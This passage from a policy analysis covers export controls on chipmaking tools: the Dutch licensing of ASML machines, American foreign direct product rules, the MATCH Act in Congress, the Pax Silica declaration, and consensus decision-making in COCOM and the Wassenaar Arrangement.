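- preserving Dutch technological leadership

Officials look at the machine's properties and possible uses, the end user and the country. The Dutch technology outlet Computable reported that the foreign ministry insisted this was not an export ban. CSIS reads the second and third aims as part of the "public security" that Article 9 allows. That reading is generous, since it would let the government refuse a harmless buyer to protect the Dutch lead in lithography.

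The Dutch minister can attach conditions to a licence and can later revoke it for errors in the application, breaches of the conditions, or reasons of national foreign and security policy. The last ground leaves wide discretion. In September 2023 the government issued licences that let ASML keep shipping newer immersion machines to China through January 2024. It revoked those for the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i that January, after American officials objected to the scale of the shipments.

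The order has no appeal procedure of its own, but ASML can object and then go to court under general Dutch administrative law. The Chinese buyer has no role in the application and would have to show that the decision affects it directly enough to give it standing. Even then, a Dutch court could review the minister's decision but not the American request that may have prompted it.

### How allies escape the American rules

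In October 2023 BIS claimed authority over the older immersion machines that the Dutch had left out of their controls. An exporter needed an American licence to send one to a factory for advanced chips if the machine contained any American parts. For almost a year, ASML could need permission from Washington, but not from the Dutch government, to ship an NXT:1980i from the Netherlands.

In September 2024 the Dutch added the older machines to their own list, which brought their controls into line with the American ones. The explanatory note to the amendment, *Wijziging van de Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2024), cites the machines' possible role in making chips for advanced military uses and does not mention the United States. As Dylan explains, the change ended the American claim to authority over these machines. The Dutch could again decide on their export,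 but they had adopted the control that Washington wanted.

The list changed again in November 2025, when an EU update extended the control on the newest immersion machines to the whole EU. The Commission had included items that lacked unanimous support in the multilateral regimes but that EU member states backed, according to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*. The older immersion machines stayed on the Dutch national list, as the Dutch government's *Intrekking van de Regeling aanvullende controlemaatregelen* (2025) shows.

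| ASML machine bound for China | Before September 2023 | September 2023 to September 2024 | September 2024 to November 2025 | Since November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV | Dutch licence, EU list | Dutch licence, EU list | Dutch licence, EU list | Dutch licence, EU list |
| NXT:2000i, 2050i, 2100i | No licence | Dutch licence, national list | Dutch licence, national list | Dutch licence, EU list |
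| NXT:1970i, 1980i | No licence | US licence from October 2023, for advanced-chip factories | Dutch licence, national list | Dutch licence, national list |

The EU listing spreads power a little, because the Netherlands can no longer drop the licence requirement for the newest immersion machines by itself. But the Dutch government still decides whether to grant ASML licences.

In December 2024 the United States introduced two new versions of the foreign direct product rule, each with an exemption for allies, in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The first covers specified advanced tools bound for China and certain other countries. The second covers a wider range of tools in deals that involve designated Entity List firms, which BIS selected for their part in advanced chipmaking.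 Both can apply to a foreign tool merely because it contains a chip made with American equipment, and almost every modern chipmaking tool needs chips to work. Under the second version, BIS tells exporters to treat any chip in a tool as a warning sign that the rule applies.

The exemption removes much of this coverage. Under the first version, a company needs no American licence if it exports from a country on a special American list, or from one with equivalent controls, provided that neither its headquarters nor its ultimate parent is in a target country. The second version also generally exempts exports from the listed countries. BIS explains that their governments belong to multilateral export control regimes and have their own legal power to control the tools. According to Dylan, the new rules apply to ASML's machines when someone re-exports them from third countries.

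An exempt government can decide individual sales, but Washington decides which countries are exempt and can change the terms. Pettit would still call this domination, even if the United States rarely used the power. One former American official told Dylan that the foreign direct product rule had been a "pistol on the table" throughout the talks with the Dutch. The Dutch cabinet has objected to the MATCH Act, a bill in Congress that would apply the rule to allies that fail to match American controls.

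### Older machines, parts and servicing

The biggest gap was the year in which the Dutch list left out older immersion machines. Just Security's *It Takes More Than Two to Tango* describes how Chinese firms stockpiled them and used them for multi-patterning, which splits one dense pattern into several coarser ones and prints them in turn to produce finer features than a single exposure could. This takes more steps and time, but it lets older machines do some of the work of the controlled ones. Just Security treats the older machines as effectively exempt from licensing until September 2024, although the American rule of October 2023 did cover some sales, depending on what kind of chip the buyer's factory would make.

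Newer machines also reached China before the licences ended. Dylan cites reports that 21 DUV machines went there in October 2023 and 16 in November. China's share of ASML's sales of immersion machines rose from 26 per cent in 2022 to 45 per cent in 2023.

Parts are harder to control than whole machines. The Dutch order covers parts designed specially for listed tools, but not general-purpose pumps or valves. Many important components also come from countries outside the 2023 understanding. The German firms Zeiss and Trumpf, for example, make the mirrors and lasers for EUV machines. CSIS argued that Germany and South Korea, which makes some chip tools, needed to join. Components matter most to Chinese firms that want to build their own machines. The leading one, SMEE, depended on foreign light sources, mirrors and laser amplifiers when the United States put it on the Entity List in December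 2022.

Export controls cannot remove machines already in Chinese factories, but those machines need maintenance. ASML's engineers work on site with customers' machines, and Dylan notes that some repairs require skills learned only from experience. Until September 2023, firms could service the newer immersion machines in China without a licence. Since then, the Dutch control list has covered special parts for these machines, and software and technology for their use, so much of the servicing now needs a licence. American law goes further by restricting how US citizens and companies may support advanced chipmaking in China, wherever the tools were made. The 2023 Dutch order had no comparable rule for Dutch engineers.

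The Dutch have since closed some of these gaps. From April 2025 the Dutch government's *Wijziging van de Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2025) extended the list to more deposition tools, machines that inspect wafers for defects, and software that optimises lithography masks. It also added equipment that raises the output of a listed immersion machine by as little as 1 per cent. Without that last entry, a Chinese factory that could not buy another machine might still have bought upgrades to make more chips with the machines it had.

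### Whether ASML gave the Netherlands leverage

Dylan, who previously led policy work at the UK AI Security Institute, chose the Netherlands to test whether owning a chokepoint gives a middle power leverage. Dylan defines leverage as the ability to change or limit a leading power's decisions because that power fears losing access. The Netherlands has a company that nobody can easily replace, so if the country still failed to gain leverage, that would suggest weaker chokepoints elsewhere are unlikely to provide it.

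Dylan interviewed former senior American and Dutch officials over a few weeks and coded their answers, but does not give the number of interviews. Their answers supported the view that the Netherlands would not have controlled immersion machines on the same schedule without American pressure. One former American official said "the Netherlands was doing this because the United States was forcing them to".

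There is also evidence of Dutch influence. The October 2022 controls cost American toolmakers sales, and Lam Research lost the most. Alan Estevez, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, publicly called the controls a "down payment" towards allied cooperation. They also addressed a long-standing Dutch complaint that American etching and deposition tools were helping Chinese factories manage without EUV. The Dutch measure took effect only in September 2023, and ASML could then keep shipping under licences it received that month.

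Dylan discounts most of this. The United States would not have adopted the October rules unless it expected them to slow Chinese chipmaking. The delay was not a Dutch victory, because the two governments had agreed on the timetable in advance. The extra shipments ended soon after American officials learned of them.

The former American officials also explained why they had not used the foreign direct product rule from the start. Most cited the Biden administration's commitment to its alliances, and some worried that foreign firms would design American parts out of their products. None mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation, and many wished they had gone further or faster. Dylan attributes this to ASML's dependence on the United States. ASML makes EUV machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy, and its subsidiary Cymer builds their light source in San Diego. If the Dutch withheld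 EUV machines, they would badly damage ASML, and Washington could respond in finance or defence as well as in chips.

Former officials may prefer to remember their restraint as generosity, and the study's "none" and "many" are hard to assess without the number of interviews. The study also defines leverage narrowly. The Netherlands and Japan never needed to threaten to withhold machines from the United States. They had more leverage from being able to keep selling to China, which CSIS estimated could have undone the American controls within a year or two. This probably gave the Dutch some influence over the timing and scope of the controls. Schreinemacher described the choice of Dutch controls as surgical, and the older machines stayed off the list for a year. But Washington could respond with the foreign direct product rule, so the Dutch had no realistic option to refuse the controls.

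Evidence about Japan is much thinner, since Dylan interviewed no Japanese officials. Nishimura said in February 2023 that Japanese companies had reported no significant direct impact from the American rules, and he later expected Japan's own rules to have little effect on their earnings. If he was right, Japan had less reason than the Netherlands to bargain hard. Japan's wider coverage of immersion machines is weak evidence of how hard it bargained, because it had few sales of them to lose.

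The study is hard to reconcile with the popular advice that middle powers should specialise. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends this as one of four strategies, in which a country concentrates on one or two parts of the supply chain until others cannot do without it. It cites ASML as an example that gives the Netherlands "a geopolitical bargaining chip". Dylan sets three conditions for such a bargaining chip to work. The leading power must be unable to replace the asset easily, losing it must harm that power more than withholding it harms the owner, and the owner must be able to withstand escalation for some time. The Netherlands clearly meets the first condition, but on Dylan's evidence it fails the other two.

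The advice is sounder if the aim is to trade rather than threaten. Chatham House suggests that specialised countries screen foreign takeovers and offer AI companies their capabilities in return for guaranteed long-term access to models or compute. The Dutch talks did not test such a bargain, because they were about what the Netherlands would stop selling to China. But an American company's guarantee would last only as long as American export rules allowed the company to honour it.

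### Three governments without a joint body

Very few people take part in the arrangement. Three governments negotiated it, and the Dutch parliament received a letter about a measure that needed no vote. Japan took public comments on its draft for a month. BIS also invited comments on its December 2024 rules, but only after they had taken effect. Toolmakers had much better access. The Dutch government involved them in preparing its later amendments, and Dylan's interviewees described ASML and Dutch officials negotiating jointly with the Americans. Buyers in China had no comparable role.

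The understanding between the three governments is secret, but each government publishes which tools need a licence, down to fractions of a nanometre, and the Dutch orders come with explanatory notes. These rules reveal little about how often a government refuses a licence. CSIS pointed out that the Dutch could move from case-by-case review to a presumption of denial without announcing it. The three governments publish no joint criteria or reasons for refusals, so outsiders cannot apply the check that Buchanan and Keohane ask for.

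The lack of an agreed public text also hurt the members. When the Americans discovered the extent of ASML's shipments in late 2023, they and the Dutch disagreed about what the Dutch had promised. A former American official told Dylan that the commitment had been "garbled or misunderstood or not totally embraced". A published text would have let parliaments and companies judge who was right.

The controls have had mixed results. The Dutch have refused licences for EUV machines since 2019, but the controls on immersion machines came late enough for China to stockpile them first. In December 2024 BIS called its earlier controls effective, but also found that Chinese firms of concern were still buying foreign-made tools that depended on American technology. It is hard to tell how much more the three countries together have slowed Chinese chipmaking than the American rules would have alone.

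A joint body might have closed the largest gap sooner if any two of the three countries could have imposed a common control. By October 2023 Japan controlled the older immersion machines and the United States claimed authority over many sales of them. The Dutch held out for almost another year, but under that rule a common control could have taken effect that October. If the body had required all three to agree, the Netherlands could have kept the machines off the common list indefinitely, and the United States would have had the same reason to act alone.

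## Coordination under American pressure in the MATCH Act and Pax Silica

The United States relied mainly on persuasion to bring the Netherlands and Japan into line on chipmaking tools, with the foreign direct product rule available if persuasion failed. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would give allied governments a few months to adopt controls with the same practical effect as the American ones. If a country missed that deadline, American officials would have to control its exports themselves. Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, and ten colleagues from both parties introduced the bill in the House as H.R. 8170 on 2 April 2026. The Senate version is S. 4281.

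The bill would also force the US government to act. BIS used to update its chip controls every year, but it has made no substantive change since December 2024, and the Trump administration has considered loosening them, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* Meanwhile, the State Department has been collecting signatures for Pax Silica, a supply-chain declaration that requires much less of the countries that join.

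### The timetable as introduced

The first version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) assigns the work to the head of BIS and the Secretary of State, in coordination with the Energy and Defense departments. The time allowed for the work begins when the bill becomes law.

1. Within 60 days, the officials list the chokepoint tools and the factories that the controls should cover. A tool or component qualifies if no "country of concern" makes a comparable one in high volume. These countries are China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia, plus any that the Secretary of State adds from an existing American list.
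2. From the first day, they also negotiate with every "allied supplier country", meaning any country that makes the listed tools and is not itself a country of concern.
3. At 150 days, they either certify to two congressional committees that all these countries have matching controls or name the ones that do not.
4. If they cannot certify this, they must issue regulations that put the missing countries' tools under American jurisdiction.

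The officials can extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally is already taking "concrete, verifiable steps" and the Secretaries of Defense and Energy agree.

To match US controls, an ally must adopt countrywide controls on the listed tools, which means refusing licences for every destination in a country of concern. It must also bar its companies from supplying or servicing almost anything at the listed factories. Dutch officials currently consider the buyer and the intended use when a Chinese company wants an older immersion machine to make chips for cars. Under a countrywide control, they would have to refuse whatever the chips were for. The bill makes an exception for existing factories owned by companies based outside the countries of concern, such as Samsung's plant in Xi'an.

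The definition of an allied supplier covers the Netherlands and Japan, and probably Germany, the home of Zeiss and Trumpf, because it includes makers of components. One country's refusal would affect the others. American officials can certify success only if every supplier country has matched American controls. Without that certification, they must apply export controls to the countries that fell short, but the servicing rule is not limited to those countries. As the bill is worded, Dutch engineers could come under American servicing rules because South Korea had not acted.

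Servicing covers almost any help with a machine, from installation and repairs to training and remote software updates. A ban on servicing would therefore affect even the machines that Chinese factories bought before the controls.

### A zero threshold and a conditional exemption

The bill claims authority over any foreign tool that contains controlled American content, however little, or a chip presumably designed or made with American technology. The usual threshold for controlled American content is 25 per cent of a product's value.

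This change is smaller than it looks, since a single chip can already bring many advanced tools under American rules. The bigger change is to the exemption for allies. The Netherlands and Japan now have it because they can legally control the tools themselves, but under the MATCH Act they would keep it only if they used that power as Washington wants.

An ally that missed the deadline could still match the American controls later. American officials "may" then lift the controls on its exports, but do not have to. If the same officials later decide that the ally has materially weakened its own rules, they "shall" reimpose the American controls within 60 days. The bill also carries over an exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act, the main law under which companies comment on American regulations and challenge them in court.

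The act would expire after five years. BIS could probably keep similar controls after that under the powers it already has.

### What the committee changed

The sponsors soon softened the bill. Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* attributes the changes to objections from allies and American technology companies. Baumgartner offered the new version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), for a meeting of the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 22 April.

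| | As introduced | Committee substitute |
|---|---|---|
| First review of tools and factories | 60 days | 90 days |
| Deadline for allies to match | 150 days | 240 days |
| One extension | up to 90 days | up to 60 days |
| Latest possible deadline | 240 days | 300 days |
| Licence applications | denied | presumption of denial |
| Servicing at listed factories | licence required, then denied | licence required |
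| American content that triggers the rules | more than zero | more than zero |
| Expiry | five years | five years |

The servicing entry is less lenient than it seems. The substitute no longer orders officials to refuse servicing licences, but it requires them to certify every year that they review applications "under the same standard". The preceding clause concerns a presumption of denial, so officials may still refuse most applications.

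The substitute also covers fewer factories. The first version covered any plant that Huawei or certain other Chinese firms had ever owned, and any plant whose owner had a joint venture or research agreement with them. That wording could have included a European laboratory that worked with SMIC. The substitute drops that clause and no longer covers Huawei by name, but it still covers plants in China that make advanced chips and all plants belonging to Chinese toolmakers.

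Both versions of the MATCH Act place immersion DUV machines under a countrywide control. The first version names the machines and covers them "regardless of overlay", so the precision test that once kept ASML's older models off the Dutch list would not exempt them. The substitute covers them by citing an entry in the American control list without its overlay limits.

In other respects the substitute is tougher on allied governments. An ally can count as having weakened its controls through its "licensing administration policies or practices", even if its law has not changed. American officials would therefore have to judge how Dutch officials handle license applications. If the US extended its controls, BIS would also write directly to the chief executives of the foreign toolmakers to set out their duties and the penalties for breaching them.

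### The case for a deadline

The strongest evidence for the bill is the delay in controlling immersion machines. The Dutch took almost two years after the American rules of October 2022 to control all of them, and Chinese factories used the time to stockpile. A deadline of 150 or even 300 days would have made that delay much shorter.

Gaps like these hurt American firms and weaken the controls. If a Chinese factory can replace an etching tool from Lam Research with one from Tokyo Electron, Lam loses the sale and China's chipmaking hardly suffers. The sponsors name both problems in the bill, which aims to prevent circumvention and to "ensure a level global playing field". The commercial aim also matters for security, because American companies will lobby against a control that sends their customers to a competitor.

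There is also a practical argument for countrywide controls. Unlike licences for individual factories, they don't require officials to know where in the country a machine will end up or what it will make. Officials in The Hague can't easily check either once the machine is in China, and a factory can use an older immersion machine for ordinary chips one month and for multi-patterning the next.

But the bill also stops sales to factories that really do make chips for cars and washing machines, where the security case is weakest. If any American part brings a tool under American law, foreign toolmakers have a reason to stop using American parts, as some Biden officials feared. The bill could win matching controls for five years but leave the United States with less leverage afterwards.

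The substitute also mixes security with commercial rivalry. It forbids an extension that would harm American companies' technological lead over their allied competitors. Under another clause, nothing in the act directs officials to adopt unilateral controls when an ally's rules do not have the same practical effect. That protects Lam Research and Applied Materials from facing a restriction alone, but it is hard to see how it protects anyone from Chinese weapons. The same criticism applies to the Dutch aim of preserving their own technological lead.

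### The Dutch and European objections

The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, and the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, promised to do "everything in their power" to stop the bill, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). They argue that the Netherlands should decide for itself what Dutch companies sell to China. Sjoerdsma arranged to interrupt a trade mission to the United Arab Emirates for talks in Washington on 9 and 10 December.

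Maroš Šefčovič, the European trade commissioner, said that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation rather than impose them on one another.

The two objections reinforce each other against the MATCH Act, but they would lead to different answers on a joint licensing office. Šefčovič's principle could allow such an office if its members agreed to set it up. The Dutch principle, taken literally, could not, because the other members might outvote the Netherlands on a sale by ASML. Read that way, the Dutch principle defends national control, even though the Netherlands is the weaker party.

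The Dutch position also has a better claim to legitimacy in the Netherlands than elsewhere. Dutch voters have good reason to prefer decisions made in The Hague, because they can vote out Jetten's government but not the US Congress. Indian and Malaysian buyers can vote out neither, so a Dutch victory would leave them with one fewer government to satisfy but still no say in the rules.

Japan has as much at stake in principle. IO+ lists Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron among the companies the bill could affect. Tokyo Electron would be the most exposed of the three under a broad tool list, because its deposition and etching machines compete directly with American ones and the sponsors' complaint about a level playing field applies to it most obviously.

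### What ASML could lose

AlgeriaTech's *Beyond EUV* reports that China accounted for 33 per cent of ASML's revenue in 2025 and cites forecasts of about 20 per cent for 2026. IO+ also puts the share at about one-fifth. The end of Chinese stockpiling is a likelier cause of the fall than the earlier restrictions on EUV machines that AlgeriaTech cites. Those restrictions cannot be the main reason, because the Dutch have refused to license the machines for China since 2019.

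IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), drawing on the Dutch newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad*, estimates that ASML could lose up to $9 billion in sales if it were barred from both selling and servicing machines in China. This figure is best read as an upper limit, because the substitute would leave servicing subject to licences and both versions spare existing factories owned by foreign companies. A presumption of denial would still remove most new sales of immersion machines to Chinese-owned factories, and ASML could not replace repair work on the machines already there with work for other customers.

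China's falling share of ASML's sales makes the MATCH Act less costly for the Netherlands than it would have been in 2023 or 2025. It may also make the Dutch easier to pressure, because the option of selling to China gives them less influence as that share shrinks.

### The bill in Congress

The sponsors' best route into law has been the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In mid-July, Senate negotiators planned to add the MATCH Act and two other bills to their version, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). One, the AI Overwatch Act, would give Congress more power over exports of advanced AI chips. The other, the Chip Security Act, would make companies track those chips to prevent smuggling. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had already advanced versions of all three. Beijing denounced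 the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026). The House passed its own defence bill on 22 July, so the two chambers then had to agree on a common text.

In November, House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress was moving towards agreement on limiting chip exports to China. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) links the shift to a spy scandal and reports that lawmakers were pushing at least four chip bills by then.

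Reports from early December seem to contradict one another. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for adding a group of chip measures to the defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) described Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the three measures needed. Senator Jim Banks then said that colleagues' export-control measures were "baked into" the Senate bill, in remarks published on 7 December (IANS, *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now*, 2026). By contrast, IO+ reported a day later that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, thought the MATCH Act was too broad, needed amending first, and might have to wait until 2027.

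These accounts may be about different bills. Banks, who sponsors the AI Overwatch Act, was speaking mainly about that bill and did not mention the MATCH Act by name. At least four bills were under consideration, so the three that Scott approved may not have been the three from July. Gallego's remark is the better guide to the MATCH Act's prospects because it was specifically about that bill, though it was one senator's prediction.

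As of 8 December 2026, the MATCH Act was not law and its place in the defence package was still in doubt. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) bears that date, and both chambers still had to vote on the package. If the MATCH Act is left out of this defence bill and does not pass separately before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Gallego expects enough support to continue restricting chip technology in any case, so a delay would do more to give the Dutch time to negotiate the terms than to remove the threat.

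### Pax Silica

The State Department launched Pax Silica at a summit in Washington on 12 December 2025. The name combines the Latin word for peace with silica, the compound refined into silicon. Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom signed the declaration with the United States. The Netherlands attended but did not sign. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India were among the countries that joined in early 2026.

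The Pax Silica declaration covers the AI supply chain from minerals and energy to chips, data centres and models. Its signatories undertake to seek joint projects and investments, reduce their dependence on unreliable suppliers, and keep countries of concern from obtaining sensitive technology and infrastructure. The declaration is a political statement and creates no legal duties. It has no voting rule, common list of controlled goods or penalty for inaction. Each government still decides its own export licences, and the United States keeps its powers over other countries' exports.

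The Netherlands joined Pax Silica in June 2026, while it was campaigning against the MATCH Act. The two positions are compatible because Pax Silica does not change who licenses ASML's machines, so the Dutch kept the authority they were defending. Joining also gave them a place in talks on matters where they need partners, such as rare earths. And because they were trying to persuade Congress that they are a reliable ally, they had another reason to sign an American declaration, particularly one that committed them to so little. These motives are inferences from Dutch interests.

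Signing also carries a risk for the Dutch, because they have endorsed the general aim of protecting sensitive technology and Washington can cite that endorsement when it asks for a specific control. They can answer that the declaration is about cooperation and doesn't specify which machines to withhold.

India's membership is a better test of whether Pax Silica spreads power. India has engineers, money and large demand for chips, and it had no part in the 2023 understanding. It can now propose projects and may find it easier to attract investment from other members. But if Washington refused a licence for an Indian data centre, India could not use Pax Silica to overturn the decision or even demand an explanation.

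### Who would decide

Under the substitute to the MATCH Act, American officials would report on steps allies have agreed to take to "jointly control" the chokepoint tools. In the bill, joint control means that each ally adopts the same policy, not that the allies make it together. American officials would draw up the list, decide whether each ally had matched it, and report to Congress. Companies and the public could submit information during the review, but allied governments would have no vote on the result.

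Coleman's measures show how little the allies' choice would matter. Suppose a Chinese-owned factory wants an immersion machine that only ASML can supply. While the Dutch exemption lasts, the Netherlands can approve the sale alone, so its power to initiate the sale is 1. If the American rules applied as well, both governments would have to consent, and the Dutch power to initiate would fall to 1/3 if each vote is treated as a coin toss. Under the bill as introduced, it would be zero, because the bill commits the United States to refusing. The substitute's presumption of denial leaves a small chance of an exception, but only American officials could decide to make one.

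The Netherlands could regain its exemption by matching the American controls, but it would then have to refuse the same sale under Dutch law. It could choose which government blocked the sale, and it could set stricter rules than Washington's but not more lenient ones. Pettit would count this pressure as interference even if the Dutch complied before the deadline.

Real joint control would require the supplier countries to draw up the tool list together and vote on whether each member, including the United States, had kept to it. No member could have a veto, and the United States would have to give up its right to control the others' exports when it lost a vote. Congress has shown no interest in giving up that right. The Dutch would also have to accept that other governments could sometimes decide what ASML sells.

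## Export-control regimes that decide by consensus

The Netherlands has let other countries veto its exports before. Until 1994 it belonged to COCOM, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, in which any member could block another's sale of listed goods to the Soviet bloc. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced COCOM in 1996, has more than twice as many members and no power over individual sales. Both bodies adopted a consensus rule, but they applied it to different decisions, so it benefited different members.

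### COCOM's two vetoes

The United States and its main European allies created COCOM in 1949. They relied on a gentlemen's understanding instead of a treaty, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War?* By 1953 the members were essentially the NATO countries and Japan, and membership eventually reached 17. They kept separate lists for weapons, nuclear goods and industrial goods with military uses. The early controls covered hundreds of items, from basic metals to advanced electronics, according to China-US Focus.

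Every member had to agree before an item went on a list. Most sales of listed items to the Soviet bloc also needed everyone's agreement, although governments could approve some less sensitive sales themselves. If a Dutch company wanted to sell a listed computer to Poland, the Dutch government asked the committee in Paris for an exception, and a single objection could stop the sale. The consensus rule therefore favored the most permissive member when the committee was deciding what to list, and the strictest member when it was deciding on exceptions.

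The United States was usually the strictest member. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, it refused to approve exceptions for the Soviet Union for most of the next decade.

Washington also had leverage outside the committee. The Battle Act of 1951 threatened to end "all military, economic, or financial assistance" to any country that let controlled technology reach the Soviet bloc, as Just Security notes. Western Europe was then rebuilding with American money. Later, Washington's leverage came more from American technology than from aid. US law required a licence to re-export many goods with American parts, so a European company could get COCOM's approval and still need Washington's.

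In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment made under American licences. Britain and France told their companies to honour the contracts, and the United States lifted the ban within five months. Several large allies had resisted together, an option the Netherlands did not have on its own forty years later.

COCOM relied on its members to enforce its rules. In its best-known failure, Toshiba Machine of Japan sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines in the early 1980s that could shape quieter submarine propellers, with controllers supplied by Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk of Norway. Toshiba Machine got its Japanese export licence by describing the machines as a simpler model, so the other members never had a chance to veto the sale. The sale became public in 1987. COCOM could not impose penalties itself,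 and the heaviest penalty came from the US Congress, which in 1988 barred Toshiba Machine's products from the American market for three years.

In November 1993 the members of COCOM, the Cold War export-control regime, agreed that its focus on East and West no longer suited the risks they faced, and it closed on 31 March 1994, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015). Members kept using its control lists at home while they negotiated its replacement, the Wassenaar Arrangement, which Russia, Poland and Hungary helped to found. The new regime gives no member a veto over another's sales. An American veto over European sales was hard to justify without a common enemy, and a Russian veto would have been even harder to justify.

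### How Wassenaar makes a control

If the Netherlands wanted the Wassenaar list to cover a new machine for inspecting EUV masks, the plates that carry the chip pattern, Dutch officials would make a proposal. The Experts Group, in which members' technical specialists review the lists, would then work on the wording, but it can only recommend changes. The plenary, a meeting of all 42 members normally held in Vienna each December, makes the decision, and one objection there is enough to stop the proposal.

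If nobody objects, each government puts the new entry into its own law, which can take most of a year. The changes members agreed in 2024 reached the EU's common list in November 2025, as Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* reports. The next set took effect on 20 November 2026, according to *Check your material master* (2026), a guide from the trade-software company AEB.

The commitment to control listed items is political and has no treaty behind it. A footnote in the 2014 text of the founding rules records that Russia and Ukraine see the dual-use list as a reference for choosing goods that could help a country make conventional weapons. The list has more than 1,000 items in nine categories, including electronics and computers.

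Once members agree on the control lists, the exporting government alone decides each sale. Wassenaar has therefore kept COCOM's veto over the lists but dropped its veto over individual sales. Trade in an item is free until every member agrees to list it, so the consensus rule now mainly benefits the member that wants the fewest controls. The rule also protects old entries, because removing one requires consensus too.

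Even without a veto, Wassenaar's founding rules would limit what its members could agree to. The rules commit the regime to not targeting particular countries or blocs and to leaving genuine civilian trade alone. A countrywide ban on chipmaking tools for China, of the kind the MATCH Act calls for, would be hard to reconcile with either commitment.

According to the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, 26 of Wassenaar's 42 members are EU states. The others include the United States, Japan, South Korea, Russia, South Africa, Mexico, Argentina and India, which chaired the plenary in 2023. India had no part in the understanding on chipmaking tools, but it can block a Wassenaar listing just as the United States can. China, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and the Gulf monarchies are not members.

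Wassenaar admits a new member only if all existing members agree. They consider whether the applicant produces or exports arms or industrial equipment, whether its export controls work, and whether it follows the main non-proliferation agreements. A country that only buys chips would struggle to qualify. Wassenaar has no observer seats, though it does hold briefings for outsiders.

### What a denial notice does

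Wassenaar members tell one another about some of the export licences they refuse for buyers in non-member countries. For most dual-use items, they report refusals as totals twice a year. For a shorter list of sensitive items, they report each refusal, preferably within 30 days and at most within 60, and give the item, quantity, buyer, stated use and reason for refusal.

One member's refusal does not oblige the others to refuse. If Germany turns down a Malaysian company that wants a sensitive laser, the company can go to a South Korean supplier, and South Korea can approve an essentially identical sale the next day. South Korea must then inform the other members within 60 days if the German refusal was less than three years old. It need not consult Germany first, and the laser may already be in Malaysia by the time Germany hears of the sale. Members of the Australia Group, a similar regime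 for chemical and biological goods, commit to consulting before they approve a sale essentially identical to one that another member has refused.

The notices are confidential, like everything else members exchange. A refused buyer may learn the reason from the national authority, but outsiders cannot count refusals by country or check whether members treat similar buyers alike. Wassenaar publishes its lists and guidelines, so exporters know what needs a licence. It does much worse on Buchanan and Keohane's additional requirement that outsiders have enough information to test an institution's reasons.

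### The Russian veto since 2022

In December 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Wassenaar members still agreed new controls on supersonic flight technology and submarine motors, and updated the entry for high-performance computers, according to an overview by the Wassenaar Arrangement secretariat. The plenary record suggests a narrower blockage than the paralysis some accounts describe. Just Security reports that Russia has vetoed updates since 2022, and EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2025) calls progress "effectively stalled".

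The plenaries of 2023 and 2024 also changed the lists. In its *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025 amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025), the European Commission attributed the small number of changes in 2024 to Russia's behaviour. In 2025 members revised entries on lasers, cameras, parachutes and ceramic composites. They also dropped some temperature sensors and underwater lights that no longer had military significance, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). The EEAS account of the same meeting lists mostly altered thresholds, clarifications and editorial corrections.

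SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a chapter summary from the Stockholm peace research institute's yearbook, fits this evidence best. It describes small updates continuing while a Russian veto stopped several additions. According to WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025), the blocked technologies included chipmaking equipment, advanced computing chips and quantum computers, which are the most relevant here.

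Russia has an interest in blocking such controls because its weapons depend on foreign electronics. WorldECR cites President Zelensky's statement that the 549 weapons Russia used in a single night's strike in October 2025 contained nearly 103,000 foreign-made components. But the members' discussions are secret, so outsiders have to rely on other governments' accounts of who objected to what. Another member with doubts about a proposal could stay silent and let Russia take the blame.

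Reduced US participation may be another obstacle, besides Russia. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*, a commentary on the MATCH Act, reports that BIS has restricted its officials' travel to Wassenaar meetings and lost many of the experts who used to negotiate technical controls. If so, the United States has weakened its own role in the only chip-control body where it and India are equal members.

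A consensus rule can do even more damage when it also covers how the regime itself is run. The Missile Technology Control Regime, which covers missiles and drones, held no plenary in 2025 because its members could not agree on a chair. Nine EU countries are still waiting to join because of what the EEAS calls a longstanding blockage.

### Parallel lists

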